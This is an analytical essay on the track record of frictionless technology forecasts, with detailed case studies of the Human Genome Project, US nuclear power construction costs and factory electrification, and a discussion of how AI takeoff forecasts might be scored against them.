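# The track record of idealized forecasts of transformative technologies

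## What idealized forecasts leave out and how they are scored

Forecasts about a new technology concern at least four things: what it can do, what it costs to build, how many people use it, and how much it adds to economic output. Engineers can measure what it can do in a laboratory. Cost also depends on suppliers and building crews, adoption depends on buyers, and the effect on output depends on how firms and households reorganize around the technology, which can take decades. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

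The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the sequence of human DNA, is a useful case because its sponsors did so well on capability and cost. When it began in 1990, they told the US Congress that the work would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion, adjusted for inflation, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). The cost of sequencing fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, according to Collins's *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010).

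In 2000 Francis Collins, who had led the project since 1993, suggested that another 15 or 20 years would bring "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" (quoted in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*). In 2010 he called the consequences for clinical medicine so far "modest". *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (Sturdy, 2025) reviewed the British experience and found that the benefits to patients were still mostly modest or reached only fairly small groups.

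Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) can also be right about the technology and wrong about its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with him about most of what comes next, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they call the essay "eerily accurate" about the technology. They judge it mostly wrong about the direction of AI's social effects, and Kokotajlo has conceded this.

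A technology can also be widely used without raising output much. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference put the share of US adults using generative AI at 40%, the share of work hours involving it at 0.5 to 3.5%, and the gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The figures are from 2025 or earlier, and use has grown since. But they describe the same technology and country at roughly the same time, and a forecast of mass use would have scored much better than a forecast of a productivity boom.

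### Idealized forecasts and friction

An idealized forecast predicts the future from what a technology could do or cost if adoption, construction and institutions added no delay or expense. The best-known example is probably the 1954 promise of nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter". Forecasters have a good reason to work this way, because physics and engineering give them a firm basis for calculation that they lack when predicting the course of a planning inquiry.

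Friction is anything outside the core technology that slows its use or raises its cost. Six kinds recur across the technologies discussed below.

- Construction: sites, supply chains, skilled crews and the repair of faulty work all take time and money that a design on paper does not show.
- Regulation: authorities license, inspect and sometimes forbid, and they may change the rules while a project is under way.
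- Reliability: a machine that succeeds in a demonstration may still fail too often for anyone to depend on it.
- Complementary investment: users often have to buy or build something else first, such as wiring, roads, software or training.
- Demand: buyers may want less of the product than its makers can supply, or want it only at a lower price.
- Organizational change: a firm may have to redesign its work and retrain its staff before new equipment pays.

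Some forecasts fail because they were wrong about the technology or the science behind it. Much of the shortfall in genomic medicine, for example, came from biology. Researchers had hoped that a fairly small number of common genetic variants would account for much of the inherited risk of conditions such as heart disease and diabetes. Sturdy recounts that in 2007 a consortium of more than 50 British research groups compared patients who had one of seven common diseases with healthy controls. It found 24 places in the genome with a strong statistical link to disease, but the added risk at each was too small to be of much use in predicting who would fall ill. Even hospitals ready to adopt new methods immediately would have had few to adopt. A failed forecast is evidence about friction only if the technology worked and people were slow to adopt it.

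### Three ratios

A forecast makes a fast error when it predicts a result sooner, cheaper or larger than it proves to be, and a slow error when it does the reverse. Three ratios measure the size of the error. To illustrate them, suppose that in 2000 a company forecasts that a freight airship will make its first paying flight in 2008, that the first ship will cost $200 million to build, and that 50 ships will be flying in 2025.

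The timing ratio is the actual time from the forecast to the event, divided by the time forecast. If the first paying flight was forecast in 2000 to be 8 years away and it takes place in 2020, the timing ratio is 20 divided by 8, or 2.5.

The cost ratio is actual cost divided by estimated cost, both in constant prices. If the company estimated $200 million in 2000 prices and spends $450 million after prices in general have risen by half, it has spent $300 million in 2000 prices, so the cost ratio is 1.5. Without the correction for inflation, the ratio would be 2.25, which would count the general rise in prices as part of the company's overrun.

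The level ratio is the forecast quantity divided by the actual quantity on the same date. If the forecast was 50 airships flying in 2025 and the actual number was 10, the ratio is 5. If the actual number was 100, it is 0.5. The forecast is the numerator in this ratio and the denominator in the other two, so a ratio above 1 always means a fast error and a ratio below 1 a slow one.

By these measures, the genome project had a cost ratio of 0.9 and a timing ratio of about 0.83. Both are slow errors, meaning the project cost less and finished sooner than forecast. Large public projects seldom do this well on either measure.

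An event that has not happened yet gives only a minimum timing ratio. If no airship had carried paying freight by 2026, the company's ratio would be at least 26 divided by 8, or 3.25, and this minimum would rise every year until one did. Collins's transformation of medicine is an actual example. If Sturdy's verdict is right, it had not arrived by 2025, so the ratio is at least 1.25 for the 20-year date and at least 1.67 for the 15-year one. Leaving such cases out would make forecasters look more accurate than they were, since the worst misses are the most likely to be unresolved. A median is less affected by this uncertainty than an average, because a case known only to exceed 3.25 lies above a median of 2 whatever its final value. When a forecast's date is still far off, the minimum gives almost no information. Six years into a 20-year forecast it is 0.3, which is consistent with the forecast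 proving either accurate or badly wrong.

A one-year delay doubles the time on a one-year forecast but adds only 5% to a 20-year forecast, so it helps to give the years along with the timing ratio. When growth is fast, small timing errors produce large errors in level. If a fleet doubles every two years and runs four years behind schedule, the level ratio is 4, which sounds much worse than "four years late". Speeds are simpler to convert to timing ratios. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that reality was moving at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario from the year before. If that pace held, the timing ratios would be roughly 1.1 to 1.4.

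Some forecasts cannot be scored because they give no date. At the White House in June 2000, President Bill Clinton predicted that genome science would revolutionize the treatment of most human diseases, but he did not say when. Collins, who was standing beside him, later called the omission wise.

### Three ways to read a frictionless model

People who build a frictionless model, or defend one after it has missed, may have any of three claims in mind. How to interpret the model's number, and any miss, depends on which claim they mean.

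One claim is that the model gives an upper bound on real-world speed. Energy analysts use upper bounds in a disciplined way, without treating them as forecasts. For a source such as solar or wind, they calculate a "technical potential", the energy it could generate given the available land, the terrain and the performance of the equipment. The US national laboratory for renewable energy, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), describes this figure in *Energy Technical Potential* as an "upper-boundary estimate of development potential". The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Renewable Energy Technical Potentials* (2015) warns that the estimates mostly ignore economic and market limits and so do not represent what might actually get built. NLR's *Renewable Energy Economic Potential* explains a smaller figure, the economic potential, which includes only the part where electricity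 would cost less to generate than it would earn.

Even a carefully estimated upper limit can change. The economic potential of renewable generation in the United States more than tripled between 2010 and 2014 because wind and solar equipment became cheaper, according to FMLink's *NREL estimates economically viable U.S. renewable generation*. A planner who used the 2010 figure as the limit for 2014 would have been wrong by a factor of more than three, even with no mistake about friction.

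A model gives an upper bound only if everything it omits would slow the outcome, so testing that claim means checking which way each omission would push. A long run of outcomes below the bound supports the claim without proving it. One outcome above the bound refutes it, as does an omitted factor that would speed the outcome more than the other omissions would slow it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, lists shortages of training data among its omissions, which could make its dates for automation too early. It also lists the technical progress that AI might bring about outside AI itself, which could make its estimate of the economic effect too low. Because these omissions push in opposite directions, the growth figures from such a model are not an upper bound.

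A more modest claim is that the model gives a conditional forecast, which states what will happen if named conditions hold and is not tested if they fail. Climate scientists, for example, call a simulation a projection when it depends on a scenario of future emissions. JRC's *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's research center, says such a scenario rests on assumptions that "may or may not be realized". A high-emissions projection has therefore not failed if governments cut emissions and warming slows.

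Any forecaster can claim after a miss that the forecast assumed conditions that did not hold. This defense is more credible if the forecaster stated the condition in advance, outsiders can check it, and the rest of the forecast depends on it. *Evaluating the Conditionality of Judgmental Forecasts*, a Federal Reserve working paper, treats a forecast as conditional if revising the condition changes the rest of the forecast as it should. In three sets of US economic forecasts, it checks whether forecasters who changed their interest-rate assumption also adjusted the rest correctly, and it finds no strong sign of systematic failure. By the same test, a technology forecaster who assumes quick licensing should be able to give the date that follows from slow licensing. One who cannot was probably never forecasting conditionally. A condition as loose as "if nothing goes wrong" does not make the defense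 credible either, because any miss can be explained by something having gone wrong.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would be conditional on AI development "going as fast as is technically feasible". Its published materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Stating the condition is an improvement, but it cannot be applied retroactively to the older forecasts, and people will still disagree about which delays were technical.

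The least charitable claim is that the model gives a biased prediction, meaning that its makers offer it as their estimate of what will happen and their method leans one way. A single miss cannot establish that. The evidence would have to be a set of forecasts in which predictions that were too early clearly outnumber those that were too late, including in cases where the stated conditions held. Errors spread evenly on both sides would count against the claim. The forecasts must be gathered without regard to how they turned out, because people remember overoptimistic predictions, such as the flying car, and forget overly cautious ones, such as the prediction that too few people would want a telephone. If the bias is real and fairly steady, readers can correct for it. If they know that forecasts of some kind have a median timing ratio of 2, they can double the time given in the next one. It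 would be a misunderstanding to correct an upper bound or a conditional forecast this way.

### Takeoff models and the choice of comparison

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that does a substantial part of human intellectual work to AI far beyond human ability, and a takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast that transition would be. When it begins is a separate question, usually called "timelines", and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deals only with that. The usual inputs are the computing power available to AI developers, the amount of research effort, and estimates of how much AI research the systems can take over at each level of ability. The model then calculates a loop in which research produces better AI and better AI does more of the research, while new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The outputs are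 dates for milestones, normally with a spread of probabilities, and in some models a path for economic growth. The spread can be very wide. Runs of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. Only some of the model's parameter values rest on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". Older forecasts might bear on these models because they also estimated speed from technical quantities and left out most possible obstacles, and their outcomes are now known.

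How relevant past cases are to a new forecast depends on the reference class, meaning the set of past cases considered similar enough to the new one to predict its outcome. LessWrong's *outside view* gives the example of a group of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. The finishing times of similar essays are a better guide to when the next one will be ready than the student's plan. Project planners have turned this idea into a formal method called reference class forecasting. The class is obvious for essays, but strategy+business' *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management* acknowledges that it is harder to choose for ventures with few precedents, and an AI takeoff has no precedent that everyone accepts.

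The disagreement is partly about where takeoff would happen. *Lab vs. Life* points out that in *AI 2027*, researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Customers, regulators and factory managers have little chance to slow that work down, so the long delay between the electric motor and the electrified factory looks like a poor guide to its pace. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that AI advances through a back-and-forth between research and real-world use, so slow adoption also slows research. If they are right, factory electrification belongs in the reference class.

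## Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics have quoted the line ever since as the industry's broken promise. Defenders reply that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which the AEC was then studying in a secret program. Commercial reactors use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms.

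Thomas Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined the dispute in *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no evidence in Strauss's papers that the prediction was about fusion. The staff's suggestions for the speech dealt with current issues in the civilian reactor program. When radio interviewers asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". He was far more cautious about fusion, which in 1955 he called a very long-range prospect.

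Wellock also concluded that Strauss was speaking only for himself. Strauss had told the writers that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions, but that as a private person he would make a few. The power industry rejected this one. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a utility, called it "a myth", and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain electricity costs to customers. Strauss gave no date, so his prediction has no timing ratio. It is also poor evidence of what the AEC or the utilities expected.

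### Cheap fuel and expensive plants

The Cleveland executive objected that fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. A reactor needs very little uranium, and some of Strauss's listeners took cheap fuel to mean cheap electricity. Thirty years later, *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), part of an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, gave the cost of fuel, including waste disposal, as about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Operation and maintenance cost about the same. Paying for the plant added as little as 1 cent at older reactors and 10 cents or more at the most expensive new ones. Free fuel would therefore have cut the cost of generation by 30% at a cheap old reactor and by less than 7% at an expensive new one. Customers also pay for power lines and local wiring, which cost the same whatever fuel the power station uses.

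The marginal cost of nuclear electricity, the cost of supplying one more unit from an existing plant, is low. But someone has to repay the money borrowed to build the plant. Even if a utility stopped metering and charged each household a flat fee, as some water suppliers do, the fee would have to cover that debt. Forecasts of cheap nuclear power therefore depended mainly on forecasts of construction cost.

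### Forecasts of capacity

The official forecasts of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) are a fairer test than Strauss's speech. President Kennedy had asked the AEC for a "new and hard look" at nuclear power, and its 1962 report, *Civilian Nuclear Power*, projected 5,000 megawatts (MW) of US nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40,000 MW by 1980. A large modern reactor supplies about 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW).

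Both figures were fairly accurate. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports 5,036 MW in commercial service at the end of 1970, almost exactly the forecast, although only 3,267 MW had been in service a year earlier. It reports 39,815 MW at the end of 1976, so the country reached the level forecast for 1980 about three years early. By the end of 1980 the country had roughly 52,000 MW. The 1962 forecast for 1980 was too low, with a timing ratio of about 0.8.

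The AEC then repeatedly raised its forecast for 1980. The magazine Resources, in a review of 1967, listed the successive forecasts and noted that the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next.

| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (MW) | Level ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 60,000–90,000 | 1.2–1.7 |
| 1966 | 80,000–110,000 | 1.5–2.1 |
| 1967 | 120,000–170,000 (most likely 150,000) | 2.3–3.3 (2.9) |

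Forecasts normally improve as the date gets closer, but these got worse. The AEC was following plant orders, which had grown very quickly. According to Resources, the plants operating, under construction, ordered or announced in October 1967 totaled just over 58,000 MW, close to what the country had in 1980. To reach 150,000 MW by then, utilities would have had to keep ordering at the pace of the boom and finish the plants on time. The United States has still not reached 150,000 MW, so the timing ratio for the 1967 forecast is at least 4.5.

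The AEC's longer-range forecasts were worse. According to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, the AEC expected in 1972 that capacity would reach between 825 and 1,500 GW by 2000. The same paper gives actual capacity as 99 GW in May 1994. Capacity was about 98 GW in 2000, for a level ratio of 8 to 15. By 1984, utilities had ordered a total of 246 GW and canceled about 110 GW of that, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Even if they had completed every reactor they had ordered, capacity would have been less than a third of the AEC's lowest figure.

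Much of this miss came from overestimating demand for electricity. US demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most utilities had simply extended the earlier trend, without allowing for changes in economic growth or for customers' response to prices. Prices had been falling in real terms for 20 years, but between 1970 and 1982 they rose by about 4% a year. Utilities lowered their forecasts of peak demand every year from 1974, but not fast enough. Their generating capacity from all sources in 1982 was 75 GW lower than they had forecast in 1977.

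Slower growth in electricity demand could explain part of the AEC's overestimate. Over the 28 years from 1972 to 2000, growth of 7.1% a year multiplies demand by 6.8, while growth of 2.6% multiplies it by 2.1. If the AEC expected the old trend to continue, slower demand would account for roughly a factor of 3.3, leaving a factor of 2.5 unexplained at the low end of its range and 4.6 at the high end. But demand and cost are hard to separate, because expensive new plants raised electricity prices, which helped slow demand.

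The same mistake affected forecasts for energy as a whole. In the early 1970s several groups modeled total US energy use in 2000, and nearly all of their estimates were far too high. The exception was a scenario by Amory Lovins, an advocate of renewable energy, who meant it to show what was possible rather than to predict the most likely outcome.

### What 75 plants cost

The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compares utilities' cost estimates with the outcomes at 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. It uses the "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, at 1982 prices. This excludes interest and inflation, so it measures the quantities of land, labor, materials and equipment used. Lead time runs from the start of site preparation to commercial operation. The cost and timing ratios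 below compare the outcome with the estimate at the start of construction.

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at start ($ per kW) | Estimate at 90% complete | Actual cost | Cost ratio | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 583 | 623 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 877 | 1,062 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,105 | 1,407 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,773 | 1,891 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
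| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,160 | 2,346 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 1,937 | 2,132 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The largest group was the 26 plants begun in 1968 and 1969, which their owners initially expected to cost $361 per kilowatt. The owners raised that estimate to $484 when the plants were a quarter complete, $552 at the halfway point, $778 at three quarters and $877 at 90%. The final cost was $1,062, so about a quarter of the overrun appeared after the plants were 90% complete. Expected lead time also rose, from 55 months at the start to 91 months at 90% complete, and the plants took 107 months.

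The utilities were also slow to learn from earlier plants. Those that started building in 1974 and 1975 expected to pay $615 per kilowatt, slightly less than plants begun eight years earlier had actually cost. They could have seen from completed reactors that their estimates were doubtful, although fixed-price contracts had hidden the true cost of some of the early ones.

The apparent improvement in the last row may not be real. The Energy Information Administration left out plants due to open after 1986, so the slowest projects of the mid-1970s are missing, along with the canceled ones. Eight plants in the last two groups were also only about 90% complete, so the analysts had to treat the latest estimates as final. Earlier estimates at that stage had been too low, so the true ratios for those groups were probably higher.

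### Warnings at the time

A year before Strauss's speech, Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who headed the AEC's naval reactors branch, described this bias in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (1953). He wrote that an "academic" reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, and needs almost no development, but nobody is building it. A practical reactor, by contrast, he said, is under construction, behind schedule, very expensive, heavy and complicated, and takes an immense amount of work on apparently trivial items.

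Rickover gave the technical example of a typical academic design in which uranium rods, sealed in a simple metal casing in water at 600°F, would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of energy per ton. In practice, no fuel of that type had exceeded 4,000, and eight years of work had failed to produce a casing that performed well even at 200°F. Engineers eventually solved that problem, and reactors now exceed 60,000, according to a note added to the memo in 2022. They had much less success with the items on his list about cost and schedule.

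He also explained why decision makers tended to hear the optimistic side. People working on academic reactors had time to present their ideas and no experience to discourage them, while those building real ones "speak less and worry more". Averaging the available opinions would therefore not have removed the bias.

The memo usually circulates under the phrase "paper reactor", although Rickover wrote "academic". It usually carries a doubtful citation to the *Journal of Reactor Science and Engineering*. *Paper quotations, real quotations* (2006), a post on the blog NEI Nuclear Notes, reports finding no such journal in the catalogs of several research libraries, including the Library of Congress. The 2022 reproduction instead cites *The Journal of Reactor Science and Technology*, volume 3, number 3, which it describes as classified. That would explain why the journal was missing from the catalogs.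 There is little doubt about the text itself, since Rickover read it into the record of a congressional committee.

The clearest commercial warning was the money that reactor manufacturers lost on early fixed-price contracts. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than coal. General Electric, Westinghouse and some smaller firms offered similar "turnkey" contracts, under which the seller bore any overrun, until mid-1966. Montgomery and Quirk cite an AEC cost study suggesting that plants for which utilities paid about $1.25 billion cost the two big manufacturers about $2.33 billion to build, though they regard these loss estimates as "at best, educated guesses". General Electric had stopped offering the contracts in the United States by the time the first wave of orders peaked, at 31 in 1967, and it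 acknowledged in that year's annual report that the earlier deals were hurting its earnings.

The low prices helped set off the boom that carried capacity past the AEC's 1962 forecast. In effect, excessive optimism about cost led to more capacity than expected, so a forecaster judged only on capacity would have seemed too cautious.

The AEC's own first cost estimate, commissioned in 1968, is a nearly pure example of an idealized forecast. Its analysts estimated that a 1,000 MW plant would cost about $135 per kilowatt. They assumed no inflation and an unrealistically low interest rate, and they worked from a poorly defined design and an incomplete list of materials. They raised the estimate to $250 in 1969 and $350 in January 1971.

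Montgomery and Quirk nevertheless judge the utilities fairly leniently. A company choosing a plant in 1970 had only a few years of experience with large reactors, and it reasonably expected bigger units to be cheaper, as bigger coal plants had been. Coal and coal plants were also becoming more expensive, so some decisions to build reactors may have been right even though the estimates behind them were badly wrong.

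### Why the plants cost so much more

The need for more labor and material raised the cost of nuclear plants more than interest during long delays did. Including financing, the real cost of a plant rose from about $700 per kilowatt for those begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. The Energy Information Administration attributed three quarters of that increase to the overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, construction workers put in about 3.5 hours per kilowatt at a typical plant begun in 1967 and 21.6 hours at plants due for completion in 1982–85.

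New rules caused much of this. After a court decision in 1971, the AEC had to consider the full environmental impact of every plant, including those already under construction, and it kept tightening its safety standards through the decade. Florida Power & Light meant its two St. Lucie reactors to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management, and the second cost about 50% more in real terms. Across the 75 plants, overnight cost rose by about 9% for each year later that construction began, with other factors held constant. The Energy Information Administration attributed this to the combined effect of regulation and industry experience, which it could not separate because both grew steadily over time.

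Opponents of nuclear power also slowed licensing by contesting applications, but they caused only some of the delays. Montgomery and Quirk found that the average wait for an uncontested construction permit rose from 8.7 months for applications made in 1966 to 28.3 months for those made in 1970. The AEC had too few staff to handle the number of orders, and suppliers delivered large components late. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increase before 1970 to such bottlenecks, and most of the increase afterward to changes in licensing that opponents brought about.

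Plants built under the same federal rules differed widely in cost, which regulation cannot explain. Among plants under construction in 1983, the expected cost ranged from $840 per kilowatt at Duke Power's McGuire plant to about $3,500 at Shoreham on Long Island. Higher wages and a shorter building season in the Northeast explain part of the gap, and management probably explains another part. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction built for about 35% less than those that hired outside managers, and that only the utilities that managed their own projects lowered their costs with experience. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of self-management, because the utilities that chose it were perhaps more capable to begin with.

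Larger reactors disappointed as well. A reactor 25% larger would have cost 12% less per kilowatt if it had taken no longer to build. But it took 18% longer, and a delay of that length was associated with a 22% higher cost, so the larger reactor ended up about 7% more expensive per kilowatt. The analysts warn that delay may not itself cause higher cost, since redesign, rework and low morale affect both. But in their initial estimates, utilities that expected longer projects did not expect higher costs. Part of their mistake was to treat cost and schedule as separate problems.

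*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong on site. It breaks down the cost of one standard Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 accounts. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the cost increase. Workers also got less done. In one survey, they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for tools or materials, working in overcrowded areas or held up by another crew.

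Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute roughly 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. That figure doesn't cover the full cost of regulation, because it excludes design changes, some of which engineers also made for safety. For example, a newer Westinghouse design lets air cool the reactor in an emergency without pumps, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick.

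Their evidence is also hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that reactors get cheaper as more are built. Forecasters express this assumption as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. Published projections for nuclear plants use rates between 1% and 10%. The historical US rate was −115%, meaning that cost more than doubled each time capacity doubled. In three of the four standard designs that US utilities built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest.

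Builders may still have learned from experience, because rules tightened as experience accumulated and the calculation combines the two effects. Within the last group of US plants, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that estimated cost fell by 8 to 10% for each site the same utility had built on before. The safest conclusion is that individual companies did learn, but other changes raised costs faster than learning lowered them. A cost projection that includes the learning but omits the other changes will therefore be too low.

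The utilities' best defense is that nobody in 1968 could have known what the rules would be in 1975. This defense is weaker for later estimates. Even if those estimates assumed stable regulation, utilities had seen the rules change for years by 1974, and they could have added an allowance for further changes without knowing what they would be.

### Other countries and recent plants

Other countries' experience suggests that large overruns are not inherent to fission. Eash-Gates and colleagues review earlier studies which found that French costs fell when the same firm built several reactors of the same model, and that Japanese costs were stable between 1980 and 2011. Since 1990, China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median. But few independently verified cost figures are available from these countries, so the evidence is stronger on construction times than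 on costs.

Recent Western projects have repeated the American pattern. In South Carolina, the owners of the VC Summer project abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, initially estimated at $14 billion, cost more than $30 billion, unadjusted for inflation, and entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that builders at Vogtle and VC Summer had poured concrete at between an eighth and a thirteenth of the speed in the industry's cost-estimating guidelines. Finland's Olkiluoto 3, begun in 2005 for completion in 2009, started regular operation in 2023. France's Flamanville 3, begun in 2007 for completion in 2012, first supplied the grid in December 2024. Their timing ratios are above 4 and above 3 respectively, worse than for any group in the 1986 study.

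US utilities that started building reactors in the early 1970s had planned on 59 to 65 months. China's Zhangzhou 1 took about 62 months, from the start of construction in October 2019 to commercial operation in January 2025. The US schedules were therefore achievable with a large reactor, given a construction industry and a regulatory system that the United States did not have.

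## Electric motors in factories

The main surprise with electric motors was how long factories took to get the full benefit of a machine that already worked, whereas with nuclear power it was the cost of construction. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, but productivity in US manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. Electrification is therefore the standard example of a slow payoff, but it counts as a failed forecast only if someone predicted that the payoff would be quick.

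### From shafts to wires

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from the writings of engineers and factory owners of the time. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, which drove the machines through more belts. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room. Turning the shafting took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

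The first factories to drive their machines with electric motors put one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. This system, called group drive, let them shut down one department while the others kept running, and gave them more freedom in designing buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from one central shaft. But within each group, the machines still had to line up along a shaft.

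Only unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine, let managers arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them, so workers spent less time moving materials. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been, and skylights could light the floor. The US Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its building. Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. The motors' total capacity was often five to seven times what group drive needed.

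In Devine's figures, the rise in productivity closely followed the spread of motors. The last two columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

No one collected statistics on how many factory motors drove single machines, an arrangement called unit drive. Devine infers from textbooks, machine designs and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common way to power machines only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

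### What engineers predicted

The best-known predictions of cheap electricity concern households. Edison supposedly promised light so cheap that only the rich would burn candles, and Charles Steinmetz, a leading engineer at General Electric, supposedly expected electricity too cheap to meter. As usually quoted, neither prediction includes a price or a year, so neither could be scored even if the wording is authentic.

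Writers on factory power gave more specific prices, but mostly current ones. In 1888 Franklin Pope told readers of Scribner's Magazine that power from lighting circuits would ordinarily cost no more than 8 or 10 cents per horsepower-hour (about 11 to 13 cents per kilowatt-hour), according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electrification Perspectives* (2017). In 1891 Louis Bell told an audience at the Franklin Institute that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users. He said it might also be cheaper for large users if they could bring in power from a place where it cost less to produce. This conditional forecast held up well, as Taftville and other mills near water power soon electrified under those conditions.

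Companies selling motors promised savings on fuel. An engineer at one manufacturer, Crocker-Wheeler, recalled in 1901 that it had won customers by promising to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60%. The customers then found that "they were making other savings than those that had been promised", and these were larger than the savings on fuel.

Many engineers were also too cautious about unit drive. In the 1890s most of them advised against it for all but the largest machines, and an 1895 paper described putting a motor on every tool as "the extreme view". Opinion had shifted by 1904, when an engineer named G. S. Dunn said he was "perfectly confident" that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines. He was right about the direction, but unit drive took about another 15 years to become common, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for some uses in 1926.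 Dunn's timing ratio was about 3 if "soon" meant 5 years, and about 1 if it meant 15.

Some of these engineers identified the obstacles. F. B. Duncan said in 1904 that there would be no lasting progress until manufacturers completely redesigned machine tools around motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Many engineers in 1901 thought the cheap alternating-current motor would bring the ideal workshop closer if someone found an efficient way to vary its speed. That problem became less important as factories bought more specialized machines, which needed a narrower range of speeds, so a forecast that made progress depend on a better motor would have been too pessimistic.

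Some forecasts were also too high. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) cites studies from 1929 and 1933 which noted that energy use in manufacturing had grown more slowly than expected. The grandest prediction came in 1925, when Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told the state's legislature that his "Giant Power" plan for electricity could bring a transformation as great as the Industrial Revolution. Opponents blocked the plan, according to *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* in Invention & Technology, so the forecast was never tested.

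These statements are wrong in both directions, and too few include dates to establish a typical timing ratio. But they show that some engineers understood the main benefits of electric drive by about 1900, long before those benefits appeared in national statistics.

### David's explanation of the delay

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the slow shift to electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. In 1899, two decades after Edison's lamp, only 3% of US homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power used to drive factory machinery. Motors took about another 20 years to supply more than half of that power.

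David argued that this slowness was mostly rational. Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-driven plant that still worked. Many added motors to their old equipment, which increased their capital more than their output and so held down measured productivity. The largest gains required new buildings, and architects and engineers had to learn from each project how to design them. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in industries that were expanding anyway, such as tobacco and transport equipment.

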